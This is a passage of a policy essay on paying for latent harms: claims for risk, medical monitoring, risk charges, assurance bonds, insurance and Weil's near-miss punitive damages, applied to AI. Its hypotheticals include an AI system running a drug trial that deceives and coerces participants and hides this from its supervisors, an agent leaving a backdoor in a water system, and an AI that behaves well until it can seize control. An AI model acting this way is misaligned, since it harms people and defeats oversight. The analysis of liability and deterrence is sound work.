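Miceli and Segerson compare this race to sue with a bank run, in which people withdraw their savings because they expect others to. They prove that if a company can pay everyone who falls ill, all victims waiting is always a stable outcome, but a race may be one too. If it cannot, at least some victims always sue early.

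In the model, there are always some people whose risk is too small to justify the cost of suing before they fall ill. A neighbour with a 0.4% chance of illness could claim $4,000 but would spend $5,000 to get it. The most heavily exposed people therefore get the first claim on the money, and a lightly exposed person who later falls ill may find none left. Under the present rule, people who fall ill have equal claims, however likely their illness was.

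Early claims could be very expensive to process. In the coating example, the number of lawsuits would rise from about 20 to 1,000, and total legal costs would rise from $0.2 million to $10 million. However, Miceli and Segerson show that early claims can also reduce the number of lawsuits, because they may use up the defendant's money and leave people who fall ill later with no reason to sue.

They find that early claims do not make a company more careful if it could not pay for all the illnesses, because it loses everything either way. A company that could pay takes more care only if it expects that a race would bankrupt it.

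That result depends on leaving out time, which matters most for latent harms. Suppose the manufacturer has $5 million throughout. In the model, it loses $5 million whether people sue at exposure or at illness. But at a 10% discount rate, a $5 million loss in year 20 counts as only $0.74 million in year 0, so the agent buys the cheaper coating, whereas it would buy the safer one if the loss came at exposure. Miceli and Segerson also accept that early claims improve deterrence when companies fail for reasons unrelated to the claims, as many will over 20 years.

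### What American courts allow

American courts normally require an injury before they award damages. Michael Buckley, a pipefitter for a commuter railroad, worked around asbestos for about an hour each working day from 1985 to 1988, often covering himself in insulation dust. His experts estimated that this added 1% to 5% to his risk of dying from an asbestos-related disease. He had no symptoms, but he sued the railroad for his fear of cancer and the cost of future check-ups. The railroad admitted negligence.

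In *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a railway worker exposed to asbestos who had sued for emotional distress and the cost of future medical checkups. It held that a railway worker cannot recover for fear of a disease without showing symptoms of one. The Court reasoned that judges would struggle to tell real fear from exaggerated fear, and that there were too many possible claimants, since by one estimate 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work. The majority also asked whether early payments for fear would leave less money for people who later fell ill, a problem Miceli and Segerson went on to model.

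Buckley wanted $950 a year for 36 years of check-ups, a total of $34,200. A group of asbestos manufacturers had been settling claims by people with asbestos injuries for an average of about $12,500. The Court refused him a lump sum but left open more limited remedies, such as a court-supervised fund that pays for tests as people have them.

In *Norfolk & Western Railway Co. v. Ayers* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that six railway workers who already had asbestosis could recover for a genuine and serious fear of cancer as part of their pain and suffering. About one asbestosis patient in ten dies of mesothelioma, a cancer. The workers could not recover for the risk of cancer itself, because the trial judge had told the jury to award nothing for it.

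Compensation for fear is a poor substitute for a claim for risk. Two workers with the same illness and the same chance of cancer can receive different amounts because one worries more. A company cannot easily predict these awards when it decides how much care to take, and the awards do not necessarily increase with the risk.

Both decisions interpret a federal law on railway workers, so state courts can rule differently. Some have followed *Buckley*. A U.S. Department of Justice brief in *Norfolk v. Ayers* cites the Texas Supreme Court on claims for fear of disease and the Alabama Supreme Court on claims for the cost of medical tests.

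### Medical monitoring and PFAS

In current American law, the closest thing to a claim for risk is a claim for medical monitoring, which seeks the cost of tests that could catch a disease early. States disagree about whether healthy people can bring one. Jenner & Block's *Vermont Joins Growing Number of States Allowing Medical Monitoring for Alleged Exposure* lists ten states and the District of Columbia whose courts allow such claims, and Vermont has added a right by statute.

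New Hampshire's Supreme Court, by contrast, ruled in a PFOA case that people without a present physical injury cannot claim the cost of medical tests, even if their risk of disease has increased (NHPR, *NH Supreme Court rules against medical monitoring for people exposed to toxins*, 2023). Inside Class Actions' *New Hampshire Supreme Court Rejects Medical Monitoring Claims* (2023) lists seven other states with the same rule, including New York and Illinois. Colorado's Court of Appeals also rejected such claims in 2025, although federal judges had predicted that the state would probably accept them (Dechert, 2025).

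The most recent decisions leave more room for claims. Georgia's highest court considered a case about a 2024 chemical fire that led to an evacuation order for more than 17,000 people. *Georgia Supreme Court Leaves Medical Monitoring Question Open* (Alston & Bird, 2026) explains that in August 2026 the court declined to say whether medical monitoring is available. Claimants must first show a legally recognised injury, but *Ga. High Court Clarifies Equitable Relief Without Opining On Medical Monitoring* (Mealey's, 2026) notes that the injury need not be physical.

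A month later, a federal judge in Connecticut let firefighters sue over PFAS chemicals in their protective clothing. Stempel (2026) reports in *3M, DuPont must face Connecticut firefighters' lawsuit over 'forever chemicals'* that they may seek damages and medical monitoring without having symptoms. The ruling only lets the case continue. Capriel (2026) reports in *Bid For Conn. High Court Help Turned Down By PFAS Judge* that the judge has also declined for now to ask Connecticut's highest court whether state law allows monitoring claims. The firefighters sued in June 2024, so this first stage took more than two years.

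Ohio firefighter Kevin Hardwick wants monitoring for everyone in the state with detectable PFAS in their blood, about 11 million people. An appeals court threw out his first case because he could not trace the chemicals to particular companies. A claim for risk would also face this obstacle. National Law Review's *Hardwick PFAS Case and Potential Class of 11 Million People Is Back* (2026) reports that a judge allowed a new version to proceed in March 2026 and immediately asked for the appeals court's view. A bill in Congress would create a federal right to sue over significant PFAS exposure and let courts order monitoring. Congress.wiki's *PFAS Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) records no progress since the bill was introduced in December 2025.

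Monitoring can be a large penalty, but its size depends on the price of tests, not on the size of the risk. At Buckley's $950 a year, testing 1,000 people for 20 years would cost $14.1 million at a 3% discount rate. That is more than the $11.1 million value of the risk from the coating, and the testing would cost the same if the risk were a tenth as large. If no test could catch the disease early, the cost would be zero. A supervised fund may also pay out very little, as DuPont's did.

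### Windfalls, small claims and uncertain risks

If all 1,000 people receive $11,100 for the coating, about 980 never fall ill and keep the money, while the other 20 or so receive the same amount for a $1 million loss. Robinson responds, and Miceli and Segerson repeat, that people can use the award to buy insurance against the illness. In theory the awards would cover the losses, because $11.1 million invested at 3% grows to $20 million by year 20, enough to pay 20 victims in full.

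Real insurance would cost more than this. An insurer has overheads and must be ready to pay 29 victims instead of 20. If the true risk turns out to be 4%, every policy loses money at once. Danzon thought changes in the law made long-term liability hard to insure in much the same way. Many people would also spend the award on something other than insurance. A court could avoid both the windfalls and the need to shop for insurance by putting the money into a public fund that pays only those who fall ill. Either way, courts would have to bar a second lawsuit after the illness appears, or the manufacturer would pay twice.

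A fund or a class action would also avoid the cost of 1,000 small lawsuits. Rosenberg favoured handling mass exposure cases collectively. Claims for risk seem well suited to this, because people with similar exposure have similar claims until some of them fall ill. In a case about children exposed to lead, an Indiana federal judge certified a class for medical monitoring but refused to certify one for personal injury, according to Law360's *DuPont Lead Exposure Plaintiffs Get One Class Certified*.

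Courts could instead keep out trivial claims by setting a minimum risk, such as 1%. But an agent could stay below that minimum by picking a coating that exposes 4,000 people to a 0.5% risk each and causes the same 20 illnesses. It could stay below the more-likely-than-not standard in much the same way.

The uncertainty of risk estimates is harder to deal with. Buckley's own experts disagreed about the top of the range, even though asbestos is among the most studied toxins in the world. Waiting for illness gives better evidence of the danger but makes it harder to show who caused the illness.

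How much an error matters depends on the cost of precautions. The safer coating costs only $1 million more, so the agent would still buy it if the court put the risk at 0.2% instead of 2%. If it cost $10 million more, an estimate below about 1.8% would lead to the wrong choice. Errors in both directions should roughly cancel over many decisions unless courts consistently guess too low, which could easily happen if the company holds most of the data. In Ohio, Hardwick has asked for an independent science panel like the one that studied PFOA. Such a panel would improve the estimates but delay payment.

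### Whether risk is itself a harm

Another objection is that a healthy person has lost nothing. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is risk a harm?*, considers whether a driver who speeds down a street where children are playing, or a surgeon who operates drunk, has harmed anyone if nobody gets hurt. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, names Finkelstein among several philosophers who think that imposing a risk can itself be a harm.

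The legal philosopher Stephen Perry disagrees. *Lex Loci 2013* (2013), a student law journal, sets out his argument. In a deterministic world, someone with full information would know who was going to fall ill. The coating would already have harmed those people and no one else, so a 2% risk would describe only our ignorance. Finkelstein replies that this matters only if later outcomes are the only kind of harm that deserves compensation, which is the point in dispute.

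Scheuerman (2024), in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, agrees with Perry that risk alone does not set back anyone's interests. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, thinks that imposing a statistical risk, meaning a frequency in a population, should not be a legal wrong if the law requires harm. By contrast, Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, argue that people should be liable for the risks they impose.

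Robinson argued that courts already compensate people for risk. Some courts compensate patients whose doctors deprived them of a chance of recovery, and he saw no difference between losing a chance of something good and gaining a chance of something bad. In *Compensation for Mere Exposure to Risk*, Vincent argues that the two differ, using the example of a person in a room with four doors. Three lead to hungry lions and one to safety, and one of the lion doors is locked. Locking the safe door guarantees disaster, whereas unlocking the third lion door only makes disaster more likely.

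Vincent's distinction is convincing for one person but much less so for a crowd. If 1,000 people each choose an open door at random, about 333 escape. If the last lion's door is also unlocked, only about 250 escape, so about 83 more people die. Nobody can say which deaths the unlocking caused, but it almost certainly caused some. A decision about a coating for 1,000 people is much more like the case of the crowd than that of one person.

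The philosophical objection is therefore mainly about who should receive the money. Even if Perry is right that the coating leaves 980 people unharmed, the manufacturer's agent still has to choose without knowing who they are. A fund that charges the manufacturer when people are exposed, but pays only those who become sick, would give the agent the same incentive without treating risk as a harm.

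### Claims for risk from AI systems

Companies that run AI systems may know exactly whom they have exposed. The study of PFOA needed blood tests and interviews with about 69,000 people, but a company that offers a companion chatbot to children could list every user and every hour of conversation from its own logs. People who sued within months could also use records that nobody would keep for 20 years.

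The danger would be much harder to estimate. Nobody has spent 20 years following children who grew up with a companion chatbot. If a million children use one and the chance of a $1 million injury is between 0.01% and 1%, the claims are worth from $100 million to $10 billion before discounting. Precise logs would help researchers compare heavy and light users, but they would still have to wait for the injuries or find reliable early signs of them. By then, the company might have replaced the model several times. The children would also be claiming for an emotional injury that had not happened yet, and American courts have two reasons to reject such claims.

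Hidden software flaws pose a different difficulty. If an agent leaves a backdoor in a water company's control system, the company knows which households it supplies. But the chance that those households will be poisoned depends on whether someone finds the backdoor and wants to use it, and no study of past customers can measure that chance.

The manufacturer's purchasing agent is an easier case because it has the toxicity data. If its log contains a risk estimate of 2%, a court could base the award on that figure, so the manufacturer would pay for the danger its agent knew about. But developers would then have a reason to build agents that never record such estimates. A court could respond by basing the award on the data the agent had read, whether or not the agent had estimated the risk.

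## Charges, bonds, insurance and near-miss damages

People exposed to the coating can claim for risk only once they know about it, and a court may then take years to decide. Up-front pricing avoids the wait by charging the manufacturer for the risk at the time of purchase, whether or not anyone later falls ill. A regulator or an insurer can collect the money without a lawsuit. Near-miss damages do require a lawsuit, but the suit is over a small early accident rather than the much larger harm that could have happened.

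| Instrument | Who sets the price | When the manufacturer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Risk charge | A regulator | At the purchase |
| Assurance bond | A regulator, often starting from the company's own estimate | At the purchase, with a refund if no harm follows |
| Liability insurance | An insurer | Each year it holds a policy |
| Near-miss damages | A judge and jury | After a small accident that could have been much worse |

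### Risk charges

A risk charge is a fee equal to the expected harm of an act. At a 3% social discount rate, the fee for the cheaper coating is $11.1 million. If the purchasing system adds the fee to the coating's price, the agent compares a $1 million saving with an $11.1 million cost due the same day. The agent therefore buys the safer coating at any discount rate, even if it counts only the current year. Its choice also doesn't depend on the chance that the victims can prove their case or that the manufacturer will survive.

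The manufacturer could build such a charge into its own purchasing system, but it has no financial reason to set the charge high enough. After discounting at 10% and allowing for weak proof and its own possible closure, it values the late penalty at $0.81 million, which is less than the coating saves. Someone outside the company therefore has to impose the charge.

The regulator's estimate can be quite wrong without changing the agent's choice. If it understates the risk tenfold, the fee is still $1.1 million, just above the saving. If it understates the risk twelvefold, the fee is $0.92 million and the agent buys the cheaper coating. The margin is this wide only because the safer coating costs so little more. If the price difference were $5 million, the agent would buy the cheaper coating even if the regulator understated the risk by a factor of only 2.3.

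The regulator would probably get much of its data from suppliers, who sell more if they report a low risk. An agent looking for the lowest total price would then favour suppliers with optimistic safety data. If untested substances carried no fee, it would favour those too. A high default fee for untested substances, reduced when good tests show a lower risk, would give suppliers a reason to test.

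Charging for the risk of an AI model itself is harder. In AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor who once campaigned for carbon taxes, compares charging for AI risk with taxing carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two AI models of the same size can carry very different risks, depending on how their developers trained and tested them. A fee based on size would discourage AI in general without rewarding more careful developers. A toxic coating is more like carbon dioxide. Once a laboratory has measured its toxicity, the expected harm depends mainly on how many people breathe it in and how much, so a risk charge suits an agent's purchases better than the model behind the agent.

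### Assurance bonds

In 1990, the ecological economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed that a company should deposit money before it does something with uncertain environmental effects. The deposit would equal the best estimate of the worst possible damage. The company would earn interest on the deposit and get it back as it showed that the damage had not happened or would be smaller than estimated. Uncertainty about the effects would therefore cost the company money, which would give it a reason to pay for research.

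An $11.1 million bond for the coating, earning 3% interest, would be just enough to pay the expected victims in year 20. If scientists could not rule out a 10% risk of illness, a bond based on that worst case would be about $55 million. The table shows what the smaller bond costs each agent in year 0, counting the deposit as an expense and the refund as income in year 20.

| Agent | Cost if the coating is harmless | Cost if it does $20 million of harm |
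|---|---|---|
| Discounts at 3% | $0 | $11.1 million |
| Discounts at 10% | $8.1 million | $11.1 million |
| Counts only the current year | $11.1 million | $11.1 million |

All three agents refuse the toxic coating, but only the most patient one would buy a cheaper coating it knew was harmless. The others give too little weight to the refund. Jason Shogren and colleagues objected in 1993 that many firms could not afford to tie up so much cash, and that a regulator might look for excuses to keep it.

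The delay also weakens the incentive created by a bond the manufacturer has already paid. Suppose a $4 million recall in year 1 would prevent the illnesses and so secure the refund. An agent that discounts at 3% would value the refund at $11.4 million and recall the goods, but one that discounts at 10% would value it at only $3.3 million and leave them on sale. Returning part of the bond each year, as test results come in, would bring some of this incentive forward, but the manufacturer would then gain from tests designed to miss harm.

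Governments already require mining companies to post bonds to pay for restoring the land. In 2011, the US Government Accountability Office found that bonds for 57 mining operations on federal land fell $24 million short of the estimated costs. That gap was small compared with the total of about $1.5 billion in bonds, but the estimates can be far too low. When the operator of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt in 1992, the state held less than $10 million in bonds, and the clean-up has cost more than $150 million.

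Nuclear operators similarly pay into funds for dismantling their plants. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2022 that the estimated cost of dismantling EDF's British plants had roughly doubled since 2004–05, to £23.5 billion. The government put £5.1 billion into their fund in 2020. In both industries, collecting the money early did not prevent a shortfall where the estimate was too low.

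### Insurance for harm that appears decades later

Some types of liability insurance can turn a payment due in year 20 into a premium due this year. An occurrence policy covers injuries that happen while it is in force, even if the victims sue decades later. In asbestos cases, American courts often treated exposure as the start of the injury. Suppose a court would do the same for the coating, the victims have a 50% chance of proving their case, and the insurer earns 3% on its money. The expected claims would then add $5.5 million to the year 0 premium, before overheads. Even a myopic agent that saw this cost would buy the safer coating. The insurer would still owe the money if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

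A claims-made policy covers only claims that arrive while it is in force. Nobody will sue over the coating in year 0, so the coating adds nothing to that year's premium. An insurer that learns of the danger by year 19 can raise the premium or exclude the coating. Insurers have good reason to prefer these policies, since asbestos claims on old occurrence policies nearly ruined the Lloyd's of London market in the 1990s. But if a law required insurance without specifying the type, the manufacturer could buy claims-made cover and let it lapse before anyone fell ill.

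Insurers usually set a premium for the whole company once a year, so an agent choosing between coatings may see no difference in cost. For the agent to see one, the insurer would have to quote a price for each hazardous material. Even then, the price would reflect only what courts are likely to award. If a statute of repose barred every claim after ten years, the premium for a coating that causes harm only after that would fall to zero. Insurance therefore deals with delay and insolvency but not with expired claims or lost evidence.

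Insurance also creates moral hazard, because a company takes less care once someone else will pay for the harm. Insurers can offset this by inspecting the company, charging more for risky behaviour or leaving part of each loss uninsured. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm overall when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, and that they have more room to do so when companies were taking too little care to begin with. For example, a manufacturer that expects to close before year 20 already has little incentive to take care, so insurance can't weaken that incentive much.

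Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the paper. He recommends requiring a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. He would also ban pure captives, insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company. A developer insured by its own captive would pay the premium to itself, so it would gain little by reducing the risk.

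### The nuclear precedent

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the usual model for insuring a technology that could cause enormous losses. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) explains that private insurers would not cover nuclear plants at any price the utilities could pay. Today, plant owners buy about $500 million of private cover per site. If an accident costs more, all reactor owners share the excess, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Owners pay the private premium in advance but contribute to the shared layer only after an accident.

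*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) notes that the government calculated its indemnity fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed number. An operator could lower the fee by building a smaller plant but not by running a plant more safely.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for compulsory AI insurance on the nuclear model. Allen thinks the comparison has limits because the United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, in known places and under one regulator, while thousands of unrelated businesses may use the same AI model and suffer losses from the same defect. Weil's more basic objection, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), is that Price-Anderson caps what operators owe and so leaves the public to bear the largest losses. Weil considers this tolerable only where regulators know how to make the technology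 safe, as they do with reactors, and thinks AI developers should bear the risk of catastrophe themselves.

### AI insurance in late 2026

Insurers currently offer AI companies far less cover than the companies want. Allen reports that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Specialist AI policies for other businesses have maximum limits of $25 million to $50 million. Insurers limit cover partly because a defect in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once.

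Many insurers are also preparing to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed in 49 states by mid-2026, but adds that few policies contain them so far. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, one standard form removes cover for bodily injury arising from generative AI. If the manufacturer's policy included that form, its insurer could argue that the illnesses arose from the purchasing agent's decision.

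Insurance policies that don't mention AI may still cover the harm it causes without charging for the risk. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports an estimate by the insurance broker Aon that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent" in this way. A purchasing agent covered by such a policy has no premium for that risk to consider. Marsh, another large broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a backward step, and will advise clients to look elsewhere if their insurer does it.

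Insurance against hacking gives some reason to doubt that insurers will make AI safer. Allen cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that these insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and often reimbursed ransoms. Allen is more hopeful and wants the government to help develop standards that insurers can use to assess AI companies. Without such standards, an insurer knows much less about a company's AI systems than the company does.

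### Near-miss damages

Some harms would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Weil proposes charging companies for the risk of such a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a dangerous new drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it uses deception and coercion and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm.

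The participants would receive $10 million in ordinary damages. Suppose a jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that catastrophe is $2 billion, so Weil would award each participant another $20 million in punitive damages. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one victim:

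punitive award = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

- *N* is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate, here $2 billion.
- *C*ₚ is the victim's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total expected harm that the company could pay for. In the drug trial, the ratio is $100,000 to $10 million, or 1%.
- *E*ₚ measures how far preventing this kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the injury also halve that risk, *E*ₚ is 1. If they reduce it by only 10%, *E*ₚ is 0.2.
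- *E*ₐ is the average of that measure across all the harms that the company could pay for. The example treats the two as equal.

In the worked case, the developer's expected punitive damages equal the full $2 billion only if the small accident is certain to happen. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance of it, they are $200 million, a tenth of the risk. The formula corrects for this if *C*ₜ is the harm expected before deployment. *C*ₜ would then be $1 million, and each victim would receive $200 million. But Weil suggests that juries can use the harm the system has actually done, which would remove the correction. With the correction, the total award is $20 billion, which the developer may be unable to pay.

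A developer may also save more money by preventing the small accidents that warn of a catastrophe than by making the catastrophe less likely. Suppose a small accident has a 50% chance of happening and would lead to $2 billion in punitive damages, so the expected cost is $1 billion. Training the system never to deceive people in drug trials might cut the chance of that accident to 5% without reducing the risk of catastrophe, which would save the developer $900 million. Halving the risk of catastrophe would halve the damages, but if small accidents stayed just as likely, the developer would save only $500 million. Weil accepts that developers might suppress near misses in this way. He also accepts that the proposal works poorly if they expect few near misses, as they might with an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to seize control.

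American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. In addition, $20 million is 200 times each participant's loss, a higher ratio than the one the Supreme Court struck down in *State Farm*. Weil thinks state courts could change the recklessness rule but considers legislation more likely.

Near-miss damages also come too late to deter a very myopic agent, since the accident and the trial may be years away. Weil therefore suggests requiring more insurance coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities, so that a developer starts paying when it deploys the model. The insurer would also act as a check on a developer that underestimates the danger. In the AXRP interview, he puts the largest available insurance policies at around $10 billion, but the limit for AI appears to be much lower, given OpenAI's $300 million in coverage.

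### A government fee based on expert estimates

Trout has proposed charging developers directly instead of waiting for a near miss. In a 2024 paper, he objects that Weil's approach would need a major change in the law, that suitable small accidents may be hard to find, and that courts would produce erratic estimates. Such an indirect penalty might also lead companies to spend more on lawyers than on safety.

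Under his alternative, the government would promise to cover AI disasters, and developers of large models would pay a fee for each training run. An agency would estimate the damage from different disasters and survey experts, including the developers, about how likely each disaster is. The fee would increase with the computing power used in training, adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. Some of the revenue would fund safety research.

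The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. For example, if 30% of experts put the chance of a disaster above 1%, but respondents had predicted on average that only 15% would, the experts who gave that answer earn a reward. Each respondent does best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same.

Developers have a much stronger reason to lie, because their answers affect their fees. If a developer's model creates $2 billion of expected harm and its fee is based directly on its own estimate, reporting a tenth of that harm would save it $1.8 billion. Trout suggests either much larger rewards for honesty or leaving a developer's answers out of its own fee. Leaving them out seems more practical, but a developer could then gain by exaggerating the risk to raise its competitors' fees. Developers might also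 agree to give low answers, so Trout would fine collusion and reward whistleblowers. He acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing.

### Wrong estimates and late penalties

All of these instruments require an estimate of a harm that has not happened, and the company with the best information usually gains by understating it. Penalizing the harm after it happens avoids much of the guesswork, but an agent that discounts the future gives the late penalty less weight, much as if the harm had been underestimated. For an agent that discounts at 10%, the late penalty for the coating is worth $0.81 million, about a fourteenth of the $11.1 million expected harm. A regulator that imposed a charge now but understated the risk by a factor of ten would still deter this agent more than the courts would. For an agent that ignores everything after this year, any charge imposed now is an improvement.

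A charge has less advantage over a late penalty when the agent is patient. At a 3% discount rate, the late penalty is worth $3.0 million, so a charge that understated the risk fivefold, at $2.2 million, would deter less than the penalty. A charge can also be too high. If the coating were harmless and the regulator still charged $11.1 million, the manufacturer would give up a $1 million saving without preventing any harm. An excessive charge on a valuable medicine could do far more harm than it was meant to prevent.

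Loss estimates can improve before anyone is hurt. After the September 2001 attacks, the US government set up a terrorism insurance programme that requires insurers to estimate each year what they would lose in hypothetical attacks. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes adapting this exercise to AI. The adapted exercise would show which companies face the largest losses in a given scenario, though not how likely the scenario is.

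A regulator can also punish the understatement itself. The manufacturer can gain at most $1 million by lying about the coating, which is what it saves by not buying the safer one. If there is a 10% chance that an inspector will compare its report with the toxicity data this year, a fine of more than $10 million makes lying unprofitable. This works only when the company has the data, because an honest estimate may be just as wrong if nobody has tested the coating.

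### Bills and laws in 2025 and 2026

No major US law or bill on advanced AI from 2025 or 2026 appears to require a risk charge, a bond or near-miss damages. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bills before Congress in September would introduce audits, powers to suspend or shut down AI systems, and guidelines for tracking AI agents. Anthropic's draft federal bill relies on testing, reporting and court orders to halt dangerous models, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

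The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has backed this approach, but legal experts doubt that current law is strong enough (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

The model bill summarized in Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers strictly liable for harms such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering an injury, which would help people with latent illnesses. But the summary lists no insurance or bond requirement, so a developer could still lose no more than its assets.

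A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. If it became law, insurers would have less reason to charge developers for those harms in advance.

The closest existing requirement is California's rule that companies testing driverless cars must show they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. The amount does not depend on how careful the company is.
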